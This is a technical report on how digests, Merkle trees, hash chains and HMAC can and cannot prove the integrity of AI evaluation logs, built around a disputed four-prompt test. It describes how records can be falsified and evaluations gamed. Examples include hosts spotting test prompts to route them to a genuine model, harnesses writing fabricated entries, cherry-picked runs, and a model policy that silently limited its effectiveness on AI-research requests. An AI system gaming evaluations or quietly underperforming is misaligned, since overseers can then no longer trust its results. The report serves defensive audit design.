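# Digests, signatures and attestation: what they can and cannot prove about AI evaluation records

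## What an evaluation log claims and how it could be false

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator sends inputs to an AI system, collects the outputs and judges them, for instance to learn whether a chatbot will help with a crime or whether a coding assistant can repair a program. The evaluation log is a file that lists the inputs, the outputs, the times and the name of the model. Most people who later rely on the result did not watch the test and have only the log.

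An integrity label is a value attached to an evaluation record so that others can check where the record came from or whether it has changed. Digests, message authentication codes, digital signatures, timestamps, receipts from public logs and hardware attestation are all integrity labels. They come from cryptography and computer security, and each proves something different. Which ones help depends on what the log's publisher claims and how that claim could be false.

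In this report, the stimulus is the input that an evaluator sends, such as a prompt or a task. The target is the system under test, including both the model and the service that hosts it. The harness is the software that sends the stimuli to the target and writes the log.

### Four prompts and a dispute

Suppose an institute sends four prompts, p1 to p4, to a developer's hosted model and publishes a log with four entries. The table shortens the texts, but the log would contain them in full.

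| Entry | Prompt | Answer | Time (UTC) | Model name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | Explain how a door lock works | An explanation | 14:02:07 | model-A |
| p2 | Write a threatening letter to a neighbour | A refusal | 14:02:49 | model-A |
| p3 | Write a program that guesses a router's password | A program | 14:03:31 | model-A |
| p4 | Summarise a news article | A summary | 14:04:15 | model-A |

In each row, the institute claims that it sent the prompt at the time shown, that model-A received it, and that model-A sent back the response shown. By publishing the four rows as "the test", the institute also claims that there were no other runs, although no row contains that claim.

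The institute reports that the model complied with p3, and the developer says the model refused. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an AI agent until it specifies the policy at issue, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. Neither side meets that standard, because neither has said how many times the institute tried p3, which version of model-A it reached, or whether the institute's file or the one on the developer's servers should settle the dispute.

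### The parties and what they could gain

An institute builds its reputation by finding problems, so it has an incentive to report that a model wrote a password guesser rather than that it refused four times. An evaluator paid by the developer may have the opposite incentive, since a clean report brings the next contract. Either could also save money by inventing model calls it never made.

The developer wants good scores and, on prompts like p3, refusals, and it can get them without forging anything. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people vote between the answers of two models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents how it let a small group of providers test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

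The host, which may be the developer or a cloud company, runs the model on its machines and answers requests over the internet. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the most obvious motive for swapping the model, which is that customers pay by the model's name and a smaller or compressed model behind the same name costs less to run. A busy host might also reroute requests with no ill intent. The paper also considers an attack aimed at evaluators, in which the host recognises well-known test prompts, sends those to the genuine model and serves everybody else the cheaper one. Every row of the institute's log would then be correct, but its readers would still have a false idea of what customers get.

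A host may also treat some requests differently for reasons other than cost. The system card of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, allowed for limiting the model's effectiveness, without notifying the user, on requests aimed at building frontier language models (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). After protests, the company apologised and decided to make those safeguards visible (Fortune, 2026).

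The harness is a program and gains nothing from a false record, but whoever runs it can alter the program. This matters because the harness is usually the only writer of the record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running AI agents (models that act by calling software tools) and found this to be true of all sixteen.

Outside readers are usually the people a false log would deceive, but a rival company or a campaigner could benefit from changing a line in the file before passing it on.

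A log can also mislead when everyone is honest. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company misrouted some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. An institute testing during the worst hour of misrouting would have logged the right model name above degraded answers. Anthropic's own evaluations had not captured the problem that users were reporting. Bugs in the harness can also make a log incomplete. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per turn. Dai and colleagues found that when the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. With one vendor's model, rejections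 of this or one similar kind left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs.

### Five histories

At least five different courses of events could lie behind a misleading entry for p3.

1. Someone edited the answer afterwards. The model refused, and a person with access to the file replaced the refusal with a program.
2. The prompt changed, or lost a part, before it reached the model. The institute logged the words it meant to send, and the model answered other words.
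3. Another model answered. The name in the last column is the one the institute asked for.
4. The publisher left other runs out. The institute sent p3 many times and published the run that suited it.
5. The call never took place. Someone made up the row, or the harness filled it in after a failed connection.

Dai and colleagues name three ways a record can be wrong: rewriting, omission and fabrication. These cover histories 1, 4 and 5, where the fault is in the file. But in histories 2 and 3, the harness may have accurately recorded everything it sent and received, because the change happened at the host.

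Careful readers often miss a subtle edit. Dai and colleagues altered 115 agent records in one place each and showed the originals and the altered copies separately to language models and to people. The best model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean records. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the clean records. The human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers had screened the alterations for subtlety, so clumsy forgeries would be easier to catch, but someone forging p3 would have good reason to be careful.

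Hosts routinely change prompts. Many put a standing instruction, the system prompt, before whatever the user sends, and *API-TAIL* (2026) counts default system prompts among the legitimate choices of an honest provider. These prompts can have a large effect. When Cai and colleagues placed one sentence before the user's words, telling models from other companies that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, the models mostly identified themselves that way. The same experiment shows that asking a model to identify itself is not a reliable check for history 3.

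The answer itself doesn't reveal a substitute either. A host can send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, and *API-TAIL* calls such partial substitution "invisible in any single response". When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their compressed versions, accuracy stayed around 50%, about the same as guessing. They could compare thousands of samples, while the institute has only four answers.

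Substitution also happens openly, and it causes confusion much like the dispute over p3. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how this affected tests of Claude Fable 5. Classifiers screened each prompt and blocked those they flagged from reaching the model. Evaluators using the API then got a refusal. In Anthropic's own applications, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Evaluators had to decide how to count these cases. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI reported a score of 93.18% when it included the older model's answers and 55.56% when it counted every refusal as a failure.

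The same could happen with model-A. If the developer's classifier blocked p3 and a substitute model wrote the program, the institute's harness would record the program under the name of the model it had requested. The institute could then sincerely say "the model complied", and the developer could sincerely say "our model refused".

A good harness can avoid this confusion. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the company's interface now gives the name of the model that produced each answer. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect, the harness of the UK's AI Security Institute, logs both the requested and the serving model. Some details are still easy to miss. After a switch, the interface can send later turns of the same conversation straight to the stand-in for about an hour, without the marker that announced the first handover, so p4 might also have gone to the stand-in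 if the institute had asked all four questions in one conversation. More fundamentally, the host supplies the model name in the response, so a host that meant to hide a substitution would fill in the expected name.

History 4 can occur even if every row in the log is true. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a program on another. Suppose model-A complies with p3 with probability 5% on each attempt. An institute that makes twenty independent attempts will get at least one program with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. It can then publish a four-entry log that includes one successful attempt at p3 and omits the others. If the developer reruns p3 once to check, it will get a refusal with probability 95% and may conclude that the institute lied.

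When a log records a model call that never took place, the cause is probably more often an accident than fabrication. If a prompt never reaches the model, there is no answer, and a hurried evaluator can mistake the missing answer for a refusal. *GreyZone* (2026) warns that delivery failures and timeouts do not by themselves show that an agent resisted an attack. A real refusal can also be mistaken for a failure, because under Inspect's default settings it typically scores zero, which UK AISI describes as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task".

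### Six questions

Readers who ask whether they can trust a log are usually asking several questions at once. It helps to separate them, because a label may settle only one.

*Are the bytes unchanged?* A label can show whether a file's bytes have changed since someone made the label. This check detects a later edit to p3, but not one the institute made before labelling the file.

Labels that show who made a claim depend on keys, which are long, unpredictable numbers that a program uses to make or check labels. A key pair consists of a private key, which the owner keeps secret and uses to sign, and a mathematically linked public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. If the institute signs its log, readers know whom to hold responsible for the entry on p3, but the signature doesn't show them what happened on p3.

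The log's timestamp, 14:03:31, is text that the harness wrote using a clock the institute controls, so it could be false. The developer may want to know whether the entry existed before the dispute began, and a reader may want proof that the answer came after the question. A nonce can provide the second kind of proof. It is a fresh value, used once, that the questioner puts into a request so that a reply bound to it cannot be older than the request.

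*What software ran?* Histories 2 and 3 depend on the answer to this question. The answer has to cover the filters and routing code in front of the model as well as the model itself, since a log naming model-A would still mislead if a gateway rewrote the prompts before the genuine model-A received them.

Financial auditors distinguish occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened, from completeness, which means that every event was recorded. Zhao applies this distinction to AI agents with a hypothetical example in which an agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four.

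A valid hash chain does not show that a log is true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain, which links each log entry to the one before, to the coding harness aider. They then made aider write false entries in 28 runs, omitting a reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the others. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Evaluators must also make a judgement that no record of the exchange contains. *GreyZone* points out that an agent saying it has disclosed private information does not establish a leak, because the evaluator needs evidence that the information reached somebody. Similarly, the program under p3 might be the model's own work and yet guess no passwords. The institute and the developer could have identical logs and still disagree about whether that is compliance.

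### The unsigned log

Many logs come with no label. In *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) propose a common format in which agents built with different tools can show an evaluator their answers and tool calls. Their software runs the tests and records the results, but they acknowledge that the current release produces "unsigned JSON and HTML artifacts that any party in the chain could edit". They plan to add digests of the test definition, agent version and model identifiers, and a cryptographic attestation over the report, so that a third party could verify that a published result belongs to the test and agent it names.

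ECP is an early proposal, but established software is not much further along. Of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, thirteen keep no record that an outsider could check. The other three keep an append-only log, to which the software adds entries without rewriting old ones, and one of these computes a checksum over it. In all three, the software that runs the agent also writes the log. For this survey, a language model read the frameworks' source code. A second model from another vendor reached the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen and gave partial credit on the last.

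The institute's four rows have the same problem as ECP's reports. Anyone with a copy can open it in a text editor, replace the program under p3 with a refusal, and pass on the altered version. A reader who receives both versions cannot tell from the files which one the harness wrote.

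## Digests, Merkle roots and domain separation

A cryptographic hash function computes a short value, called a digest, from a file. If a reader had kept the digest of the harness's file from the day of the test, they could later compute a digest from each of two conflicting copies of the institute's log and see which copy had changed.

A hash function takes a message of any length and returns a fixed-length output, the digest. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, returns 32 bytes, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters. The function has no key, and the same bytes always give the same digest, so anyone who has a file can compute its digest.

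### Three properties

NIST's *Hash Functions*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, expects three properties of an approved hash function:

- Preimage resistance: given a randomly chosen digest, nobody can feasibly find a message that produces it.
- Second-preimage resistance: given a message, nobody can feasibly find a different message with the same digest.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different messages with the same digest.

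Second-preimage resistance protects a finished log against outsiders. Once readers have the digest, a rival who wants to replace the program under p3 with a refusal must find a different file with the same digest.

The institute has an easier task because it writes the log itself. Unless the hash function is collision resistant, the institute could prepare one version with a program under p3 and another with a refusal, and vary the spacing and wording of both until some pair shares a digest. It could then publish that digest and later show whichever version suited it.

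Collisions are easier to find because any two messages with the same digest will do. Among N messages there are about N²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so a match becomes likely once N reaches about 2¹²⁸, which is more hashes than any computer can compute. NIST therefore rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of strength against collisions and 256 bits against preimages. Its strength against second preimages is 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the message. A one-megabyte log has about 2¹⁴ blocks, which leaves 242 bits.

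SHA-1, which dates from 1995, has failed in only one of the properties, collision resistance. Researchers announced a serious attack on it in 2005. NIST disallowed SHA-1 for digital signatures at the end of 2013 and plans to end its remaining uses by 31 December 2030. By NIST's figures, an outsider who wanted to alter a finished log under a SHA-1 digest would still face nearly 160 bits of work. The institute, which writes the log, would face fewer than 80, so SHA-1 is a poor choice when readers don't trust the log's author.

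### What a matching digest shows

If a file's digest equals the reference digest, the file has the same bytes as the one used to compute the reference. The match does not show who computed the reference, when they did it or whether the log was true.

Comparing digests also helps only if the reference digest is the right one. If the institute's website prints the log's digest beside the download link, a reader who checks the downloaded file against it will notice if the download was damaged. But an intruder who can replace the log on the website can probably replace the digest too, and the forged log will then match the new digest.

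The reference digest therefore has to reach the reader by a route the forger does not control. The institute could email it to the developer straight after the test, or print it in a paper. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) prints the digest of the specification for its receipt format, which is used for evaluations of AI agents. To alter the specification file undetected, someone would now also have to alter the copies of the paper people have already downloaded. Zhu and Chang also say they froze the specification before they wrote the software. The digest can't confirm that, because a specification written afterwards would have a digest too.

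Even if the institute is the suspected forger, an email from the institute can still be a good way for the developer to get the digest, provided it arrived before the institute had a reason to change the log. The developer then holds a copy of the digest that the institute can no longer alter.

### Two files with one meaning

A hash function works on bytes and takes no account of meaning. JSON is a text format that stores data as pairs of names and values, and many harnesses use it for their logs. These two JSON files describe the same entry:

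```
{"model": "model-A", "entry": "p3", "seconds": 2.50}

{"entry":"p3","model":"model-A","seconds":2.5}
```

The texts differ in name order, spacing and a trailing zero, so their digests differ too. A script can introduce all three changes just by opening the log and saving it again. A reader who then finds a mismatch might accuse the institute of forgery.

One solution is to keep the original file and never hash anything else. Another is a canonical form, which is a set of rules that gives every piece of data exactly one spelling. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define such a form for JSON. Their document, RFC 8785, belongs to the series that also contains the internet's standards, although it is itself only informational. The main rules are:

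- Remove all white space between the elements.
- Sort the names in every object, including objects inside other objects, but leave the order of lists alone.
- Write numbers as JavaScript does, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5 and 2e-3 becomes 0.002.
- Encode the result in UTF-8, the usual way of turning text into bytes.

Under these rules, the second file above is the canonical form of both. The institute hashes this form, and readers convert their copy to it before hashing.

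Canonical form can also remove real differences. JCS stores numbers with JavaScript's limited precision, and Rundgren and colleagues show 333333333.33333329 becoming 333333333.3333333. Above about 9 × 10¹⁵, not every whole number can be stored exactly. A time in nanoseconds since 1970 has 19 digits, and at that size representable numbers are 256 apart, so two events less than a microsecond apart can get the same time. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such numbers as text.

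JCS preserves other differences that a reader can't see. For example, Unicode, the standard list of characters, can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. JCS keeps whichever form the file contains, so two answers that look identical on screen can have different digests.

Repeated names are more dangerous because software handles them differently. If an entry contains "answer" twice, once with a refusal and once with a program, some software keeps the first value and some keeps the last. Two people could then check the same file against the same digest and read opposite answers. JCS forbids repeated names, but a program may discard one of the values without warning as it loads the file, before it can check for repeats. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) describes a protocol for recording individual decisions by running AI systems. Its verifier looks for repeated names in the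 raw text before other software can drop one.

### Guessable values

People sometimes publish a digest in order to fix a value without revealing it. Suppose the institute writes a multiple-choice question and wants to show later that it didn't change the correct answer after seeing the model's. It publishes the SHA-256 digest of one letter, which begins 6b23c0d5f35d. The developer can find the letter in four tries:

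| Letter | Start of its SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| A | 559aead08264 |
| B | df7e70e50215 |
| C | 6b23c0d5f35d |
| D | 3f39d5c348e5 |

The developer can recover the letter without breaking SHA-256, by hashing each candidate on a short list and comparing the results with the digest. Preimage resistance doesn't prevent this because it concerns a randomly chosen digest. Adding the question number to the letter before hashing would not help, since the developer knows the number. Longer texts can be just as easy to guess. If model-A refuses in one of a few dozen stock sentences, a digest of its answer to p2 hides very little.

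A commitment solves this. It is a published value that fixes a message before its author reveals it, and it needs two qualities: nobody can read the message from it, and the author can't later open it as a different message. Zhu and Chang use commitments for, among other things, the highest price a simulated buyer would pay, which is also easy to guess. Their formula is

```
commitment = HMAC-SHA256_n( tag || uint64be(|x|) || x )
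```

Here x is the value in canonical form, || joins two byte strings, uint64be(|x|) is the length of x as an eight-byte number, and the tag is a fixed text that names the kind of value. HMAC-SHA256, described in the next section, mixes a key into SHA-256. The key here is n, a nonce of 32 random bytes that the author keeps secret.

To reveal the answer, the institute publishes n and the letter C, and anyone can recompute the commitment. Until then, a developer trying the four letters would have to search 2²⁵⁶ possible nonces for each one. To claim instead that the answer was B, the institute would need another nonce that gives the same 32 bytes with that letter, which is about as hard as finding a collision in SHA-256.

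Every value needs its own nonce. If the institute reused one for a hundred questions, all the questions with answer C would have the same commitment. Opening one commitment would also reveal the nonce, and the developer could then work out the other ninety-nine answers by trying the four letters on each. The institute also has to keep the nonces, because without them nobody can check the commitments. Zhu and Chang store each nonce in an encrypted file that an auditor can open.

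### A Merkle tree for the log

With only one digest of the whole log, a reader needs the whole log to check any part of it. The institute might want to show the developer the entry for p3 while keeping its other prompts private for use in future tests. A Merkle tree allows this by repeatedly combining the digests of the entries in pairs until a single digest, the Merkle root, depends on all of them.

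Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify its tree in RFC 9162, which replaces the earlier RFC 6962. Their construction works for any list of records. Let e1 to e4 be the four log entries in canonical form and H the hash function. The tree is

```
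            R
          /   \
       N12     N34
       / \     / \
      L1  L2  L3  L4
      |   |   |   |
      e1  e2  e3  e4

L1  = H(0x00 || e1)          and likewise L2, L3, L4
N12 = H(0x01 || L1 || L2)
N34 = H(0x01 || L3 || L4)
R   = H(0x01 || N12 || N34)
```

The values L1 to L4 are the leaves, and N12, N34 and R are nodes. The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. If the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left subtree holds as many entries as the largest power of two below the total. With five entries, the first four form the left subtree and the fifth is alone on the right.

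To show that the entry for p3 belongs to the tree, the institute gives the developer e3 and an inclusion proof, which consists of the digests missing from the route between L3 and the root. These are L4 and N12. The developer, who already has R, does three calculations:

1. Compute L3 = H(0x00 || e3).
2. Compute N34 = H(0x01 || L3 || L4).
3. Compute H(0x01 || N12 || N34) and compare the result with R.

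The order matters, because H(0x01 || L4 || L3) differs from H(0x01 || L3 || L4). The developer can work out the order from the entry's position. Counting from zero, entry 3 is at position 2, which is 10 in binary. The last digit is 0, so L3 goes on the left and L4 on the right. The digit before it is 1, so N34 goes on the right and N12 on the left.

If the institute had replaced the program in e3 after R was published, L3 would change, then N34, then the result of the last step. To hide the change, the institute would have to find a collision at one of these steps. Even in a tree of a million entries, the proof contains at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

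An inclusion proof can leak information about other entries. The proof for p1 contains L2, the leaf of p2. If the developer knows the wording of p2 and model-A always refuses in the same sentence, the only unknown part of a refusal entry is the time. The developer can compute the leaf for each of the 3,600 seconds in an hour and compare it with L2 to find out whether model-A refused. A secret nonce inside each entry prevents this, for the same reason as with the multiple-choice answer.

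### The tree without its prefixes

The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 look like a formality. Without them, the tree for the same log would be

```
L1  = H(e1)                  and likewise L2, L3, L4
N12 = H(L1 || L2)
N34 = H(L3 || L4)
R   = H(N12 || N34)
```

Someone could present the 64 bytes L3 || L4 as a log entry. Its leaf is H(L3 || L4), which equals N34, so an inclusion proof containing only N12 leads to R and the check succeeds. Similarly, a two-entry log containing L1 || L2 and L3 || L4 has root R, as does a one-entry log containing N12 || N34. These two logs and the original share a root without a collision in H.

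This does little damage in a log of readable JSON, because 64 bytes of apparent noise do not look like an entry. But suppose the institute kept its texts private by making each entry the digest of a prompt followed by the digest of an answer. Every genuine entry would then look like noise too, so the institute could present L3 || L4 as the digests of another prompt and answer, refuse to disclose the texts, and supply a valid inclusion proof for a call that never took place.

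The prefixes rule this out. The input to a leaf always starts with 0x00 and the input to a node always starts with 0x01, so the two inputs can't be equal, and equal outputs would require a collision. Laurie and colleagues say that their tree needs this separation for second-preimage resistance. The prefixes protect readers who only have the root. A reader who also knows from a reliable source that the tree has four entries would catch the trick without them, since a one-step proof is too short for such a tree.

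Bitcoin has this problem. Its blocks combine transactions in a Merkle tree without prefixes, in which a parent is the double SHA-256 digest of its two children. The two children together are 64 bytes long, and a transaction can be the same length. *Consensus Cleanup*, a proposal to change Bitcoin's rules, describes two ways to fake inclusion proofs as a result. A cheat can pass off inner nodes as transactions, as in the example above, or pass off a genuine 64-byte transaction as an inner node and hang a false transaction below it. Fixing this in a system already in use is harder than including the two prefix bytes from the start. In June 2026, a fix was still being proposed for discussion. *Prohibit Merkle Internal Node Preimages That Encode Minimal 64-Byte Transactions* (Jeremy, 2026) would reject a block if the input to any of its inner nodes had the form of a minimal transaction.

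### Tags for types and lengths for fields

The two prefixes are an example of domain separation, which means adding a distinct tag before hashing so that a value made for one purpose can't be mistaken for a value made for another. *SHA-3 Derived Functions* (Kelsey, Chang and Perlner, 2016) defines it as dividing the possible inputs among applications so that no input belongs to more than one.

An evaluation log needs more than two tags. The program that guesses a router's password could be an answer in one test, and in another it could be part of a prompt that asks the model to find a bug. If the harness hashes the bare text both times, the digests are identical. Someone could then copy a digest from the list of prompts to the list of answers and, once the text came out, claim that the model had written the program. Tags prevent this:

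```
H("eval-log/v1/prompt" || newline || text)
H("eval-log/v1/answer" || newline || text)
H("eval-log/v1/entry"  || newline || text)
```

The newline marks the end of the tag. Without it, the tag "answer" followed by a text beginning with "s" would produce the same bytes as the tag "answers" followed by the rest of that text. The version number keeps a record in an old format from passing as one in a new format.

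Abak uses tags of this kind for four types of record: a decision, an instruction, the resulting action and its observed effect. Each tag contains the protocol's name and version and the record type. The verifier chooses the tag from the type stated in the record, and if the digest does not match, it does not try the other tags. Trying them all would undo the separation, because the verifier would accept a record under whichever type matched. Signed messages need similar tags for the same reason.

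Tags separate whole messages, but fields inside a message can also run together. Joining "ab" and "c" produces the same string, "abc", as joining "a" and "bc". The *TupleHash128* page in the manual for PyCryptodome, a Python cryptography library, gives this example. A bank authorises a deposit of 100 to the user joe by hashing "deposit100joe". An attacker registers the user name "000joe" and requests a deposit of 100 to that account. The bank hashes "deposit100000joe", which is also the string for a deposit of 100,000 to joe.

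In an evaluation log, the ambiguity could let someone move text from the prompt to the answer without changing the digest. Suppose the prompt is "Review this program:" followed by the program, and the model answers "I can't help with that." If the harness joins prompt and answer before hashing, the same digest fits a log in which the prompt ends at the colon and the answer starts with the program. In that log, the model would appear to have written the program.

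The remedy is to put the length of each field in front of it. Kelsey and colleagues first write how many bytes the length takes up, then the length in bits, then the text. In hexadecimal, the two cases become

```
"ab", "c"    01 10 61 62   01 08 63
"a", "bc"    01 08 61      01 10 62 63
```

The bytes 61, 62 and 63 are the letters a, b and c. The byte 10 is hexadecimal for sixteen, the number of bits in two letters. A program reading from the left can always find where each field ends, so the bytes can represent only one list of fields. TupleHash, a function that Kelsey and colleagues define for lists of strings, also includes the number of strings, so removing an empty field at the end changes the digest. Canonical JSON offers the same protection by separating the fields with quotation marks and names.

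None of this helps if a program has merged the fields before hashing. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) presents software that records whether a coding agent had permission for each action. Its component for OpenAI's Codex receives a command as a list of arguments and joins them with spaces. In a test, a list with the single argument "a b" and a list with the two arguments "a" and "b" produced the same joined command and therefore the same digest, although running the original lists printed "a b" and "ab" respectively. The test used made-up inputs and did not show that anyone could exploit the flaw in the real Codex. It does show that a digest covers only the data passed to the hash function, which may leave out part of what happened.

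### Hash chains

A harness writes its log one entry at a time and may want to fix each entry as it arrives. A hash chain does this by hashing each entry together with the digest before it. In Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, the chain starts with a row of zeros. For the institute's log, it would be

```
c0 = 000...0
c1 = H(c0 || d1)
c2 = H(c1 || d2)
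c3 = H(c2 || d3)
c4 = H(c3 || d4)
```

Here d1 to d4 are records of fixed length, such as the digests of the four entries. Changing the entry for p3 changes d3, which changes c3 and then c4, the tip of the chain. Swapping two entries also changes the tip.

The proof that the tip fixes all the entries works backwards. Suppose two different logs of four entries have the same tip. Either the inputs to the last step differ, which is a collision in H, or they are equal, and then c3 and d4 are the same in both logs. The same argument applies to c3 and each earlier step, and since the logs differ somewhere, it must reach a collision. Kao claims that logs of different lengths also lead to a collision, but that part of the proof has a gap. When both chains are traced backwards, the shorter one can reach its starting zeros while the longer one still has entries left. The longer chain then contains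 an input whose digest is all zeros, which is a preimage and need not be a collision. Finding such a preimage is just as infeasible in practice, so the chain is safe, and publishing the number of entries with the tip would remove the problem altogether.

Chains are simpler than trees, but they require longer proofs for single entries. To check the first of a million entries against the tip of a chain, a reader needs a record for each of the other 999,999. With a tree, the reader needs only 20 digests. Many systems therefore use both, writing entries to a chain and publishing a tree.

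A chain alone also doesn't reveal whether entries have been deleted from its end. If the institute deletes p4, the remaining three entries still form a valid chain with tip c3. Zhou tested this with a log of 600 entries and a separately stored checkpoint covering the first 400. Checking the log against the checkpoint revealed a deletion that left 350 entries, but not one that left 550.

The technique is old, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on dating documents. Most tools for recording what AI agents do have not adopted it. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the official documentation of eleven such tools and found none that used cryptography to make changes to stored records detectable.

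### Anyone can compute a valid root

Computing the Merkle root of the institute's log requires only the hash function, the two prefixes, the tags, the lengths and the entries, all of which are public or in the log itself. Anyone who can rewrite the log can therefore compute a new valid root for it.

An editor who replaces e3 with a false entry in the four-entry log has to recompute only L3, then N34, then R, which takes a laptop far less than a millisecond. The new root matches the new log, and the editor can produce a valid inclusion proof for the false entry. With a hash chain, the editor recomputes everything from c3 onwards. This is why the hash chain that Dai and colleagues added to a coding harness verified in all of their falsified runs. Abak describes the same weakness in the lowest of AIREP's three levels of assurance, which checks only the form of the records and their digests.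 An attacker can make up a whole new chain that passes, so this level doesn't establish who wrote the records or whether they are recent or true.

A domain-separation tag such as "institute/eval-log/v1" is text that anyone can copy, so it does not show who produced a digest. It prevents confusion between values that honest software has made for different purposes. The secret nonces in commitments keep readers from guessing a value, but they do not identify its author either, because a forger can choose new nonces for the false entries.

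A root is useful when someone obtained it before the log was changed. The table compares two situations. In the first, the institute computes the root when it publishes the log, and the reader receives both together. In the second, the institute sends the reader the root at 14:05, just after the answer to p4 arrives, and publishes the log a month later.

| What lies behind the entry for p3 | Root arrives with the log | Reader has had the root since 14:05 |
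|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone edited the answer afterwards | Detected only if the editor forgot to update the root | Detected if the edit came after 14:05 |
| 2. The prompt changed on its way to the model | Not detected | Not detected |
| 3. Another model answered | Not detected | Not detected |
| 4. The publisher left other runs out | Not detected | Detected only if the runs were in the log at 14:05 |
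| 5. The call never took place | Not detected | Detected only if someone added the row after 14:05 |

In history 1, anyone who kept the early root can tell that something changed if the published log does not match it. They can't tell from the root alone which entry changed or what it used to contain. If they had also kept the four leaves, another 128 bytes, they could identify the altered entry, but they would still need a copy of the original to read it.

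An early root can't expose histories 2 and 3, because neither involves a change to the harness's file. A digest of the prompt could expose history 2 only if someone at the target also computed a digest of the words that reached the model and compared the two.

An early root helps with history 4 only if the institute selected the rows after computing it. If the root covers a log with all twenty attempts at p3, the institute can't later publish four rows and claim that they were the whole log. But it may have made nineteen of the attempts the day before and never put them in this log, in which case the root covers only the four rows it chose. Similarly, an early root doesn't help with history 5 if the invented row was in the file by 14:05, because that row has a leaf and an inclusion proof just like the other three.

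An early root also convinces only the person who received it. If the published log does not match the developer's root, the developer may accuse the institute of changing the answer to p3. The institute can reply that it sent a different root and that the developer fabricated this one from a log of its own. Anyone could have computed either 32-byte root, so neither party can prove to a third person which one the institute sent.

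## Message authentication codes and digital signatures

Anyone can compute a Merkle root, so a root can't show who sent it. A label made with a secret key narrows the possible authors to the people who have the key. With a message authentication code, or MAC, people use the same secret key to make and check the label, which is called a tag. With a digital signature, readers have only the public key, so they can check labels but not make them.

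### HMAC

HMAC, one of the most widely used MACs, applies a hash function H twice. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft from NIST, define the tag T of a message M under a key K as

```
T = H( (K0 xor opad) || H( (K0 xor ipad) || M ) )
```

K0 is the key padded with zeros to the hash function's block length, which is 64 bytes for SHA-256. HMAC first hashes any key longer than one block. The constants ipad and opad are the bytes 0x36 and 0x5C, each repeated 64 times. Xor compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. A reader who has the key checks a tag by recomputing T and comparing the result with the tag.

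The draft is meant to replace NIST's *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008). In June 2025, NIST asked for comments on withdrawing the older standard.

The simpler method of hashing the key and the message together, as H(K || M), is unsafe with SHA-256, because someone who has seen a tag can append text to the message and compute the correct tag for the longer version without knowing the key.

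SHA-256 reads its input in blocks of 64 bytes and updates a 32-byte internal state after each one. To fill the last block, it pads the input with the byte 0x80, some zeros and the length of the input in bits. The digest is the state after the last block, so anyone with the digest can load it as the state and continue hashing.

Suppose the institute's key has 32 bytes and its log has 1,000. The padding for these 1,032 bytes is 0x80, 47 zero bytes and the number 8,256 written in eight bytes, which brings the total to 17 full blocks. A forger who wants to add text X then takes three steps:

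1. Set the state of SHA-256 to the published tag.
2. Hash X from there, with final padding for the new total length.
3. Publish the log, the old padding and X, with the result as the tag.

The result equals H(K || log || padding || X), so the institute's check accepts it. The forger needs to know only the length of the key, which is easy to guess. In a log with one entry per line, X could be another attempt at p3 that ended in a refusal. The old padding would look like a damaged line, and some programs skip damaged lines without reporting them.

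Putting the key last, as H(M || K), stops this attack but makes the tag depend on collision resistance. If two messages put the hash function in the same state before it processes the key, they have the same tag under every key.

HMAC avoids the extension attack because the inner digest stays secret. With SHA-256, the input to the outer hash is always 96 bytes, 64 from the key and 32 from the inner digest. An attacker who continues hashing from the published tag gets the digest of a longer input, which isn't the HMAC tag of any message.

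### A tag convinces only people with the key

According to Sönmez Turan and Brandão, a valid tag implies that someone who knows the key made it for that message, but this assurance does not transfer to third parties.

Suppose the institute and the developer share a key. The institute shows a journalist a version of entry 3 that contains a program, along with a tag. The developer shows the journalist a version that contains a refusal, along with another tag. The journalist can't check either tag without the key. If the parties hand it over, both tags are valid, because either party could have computed either one. The developer knows the institute made the tag on the program, because it didn't make that tag itself, but it can't prove this to the journalist.

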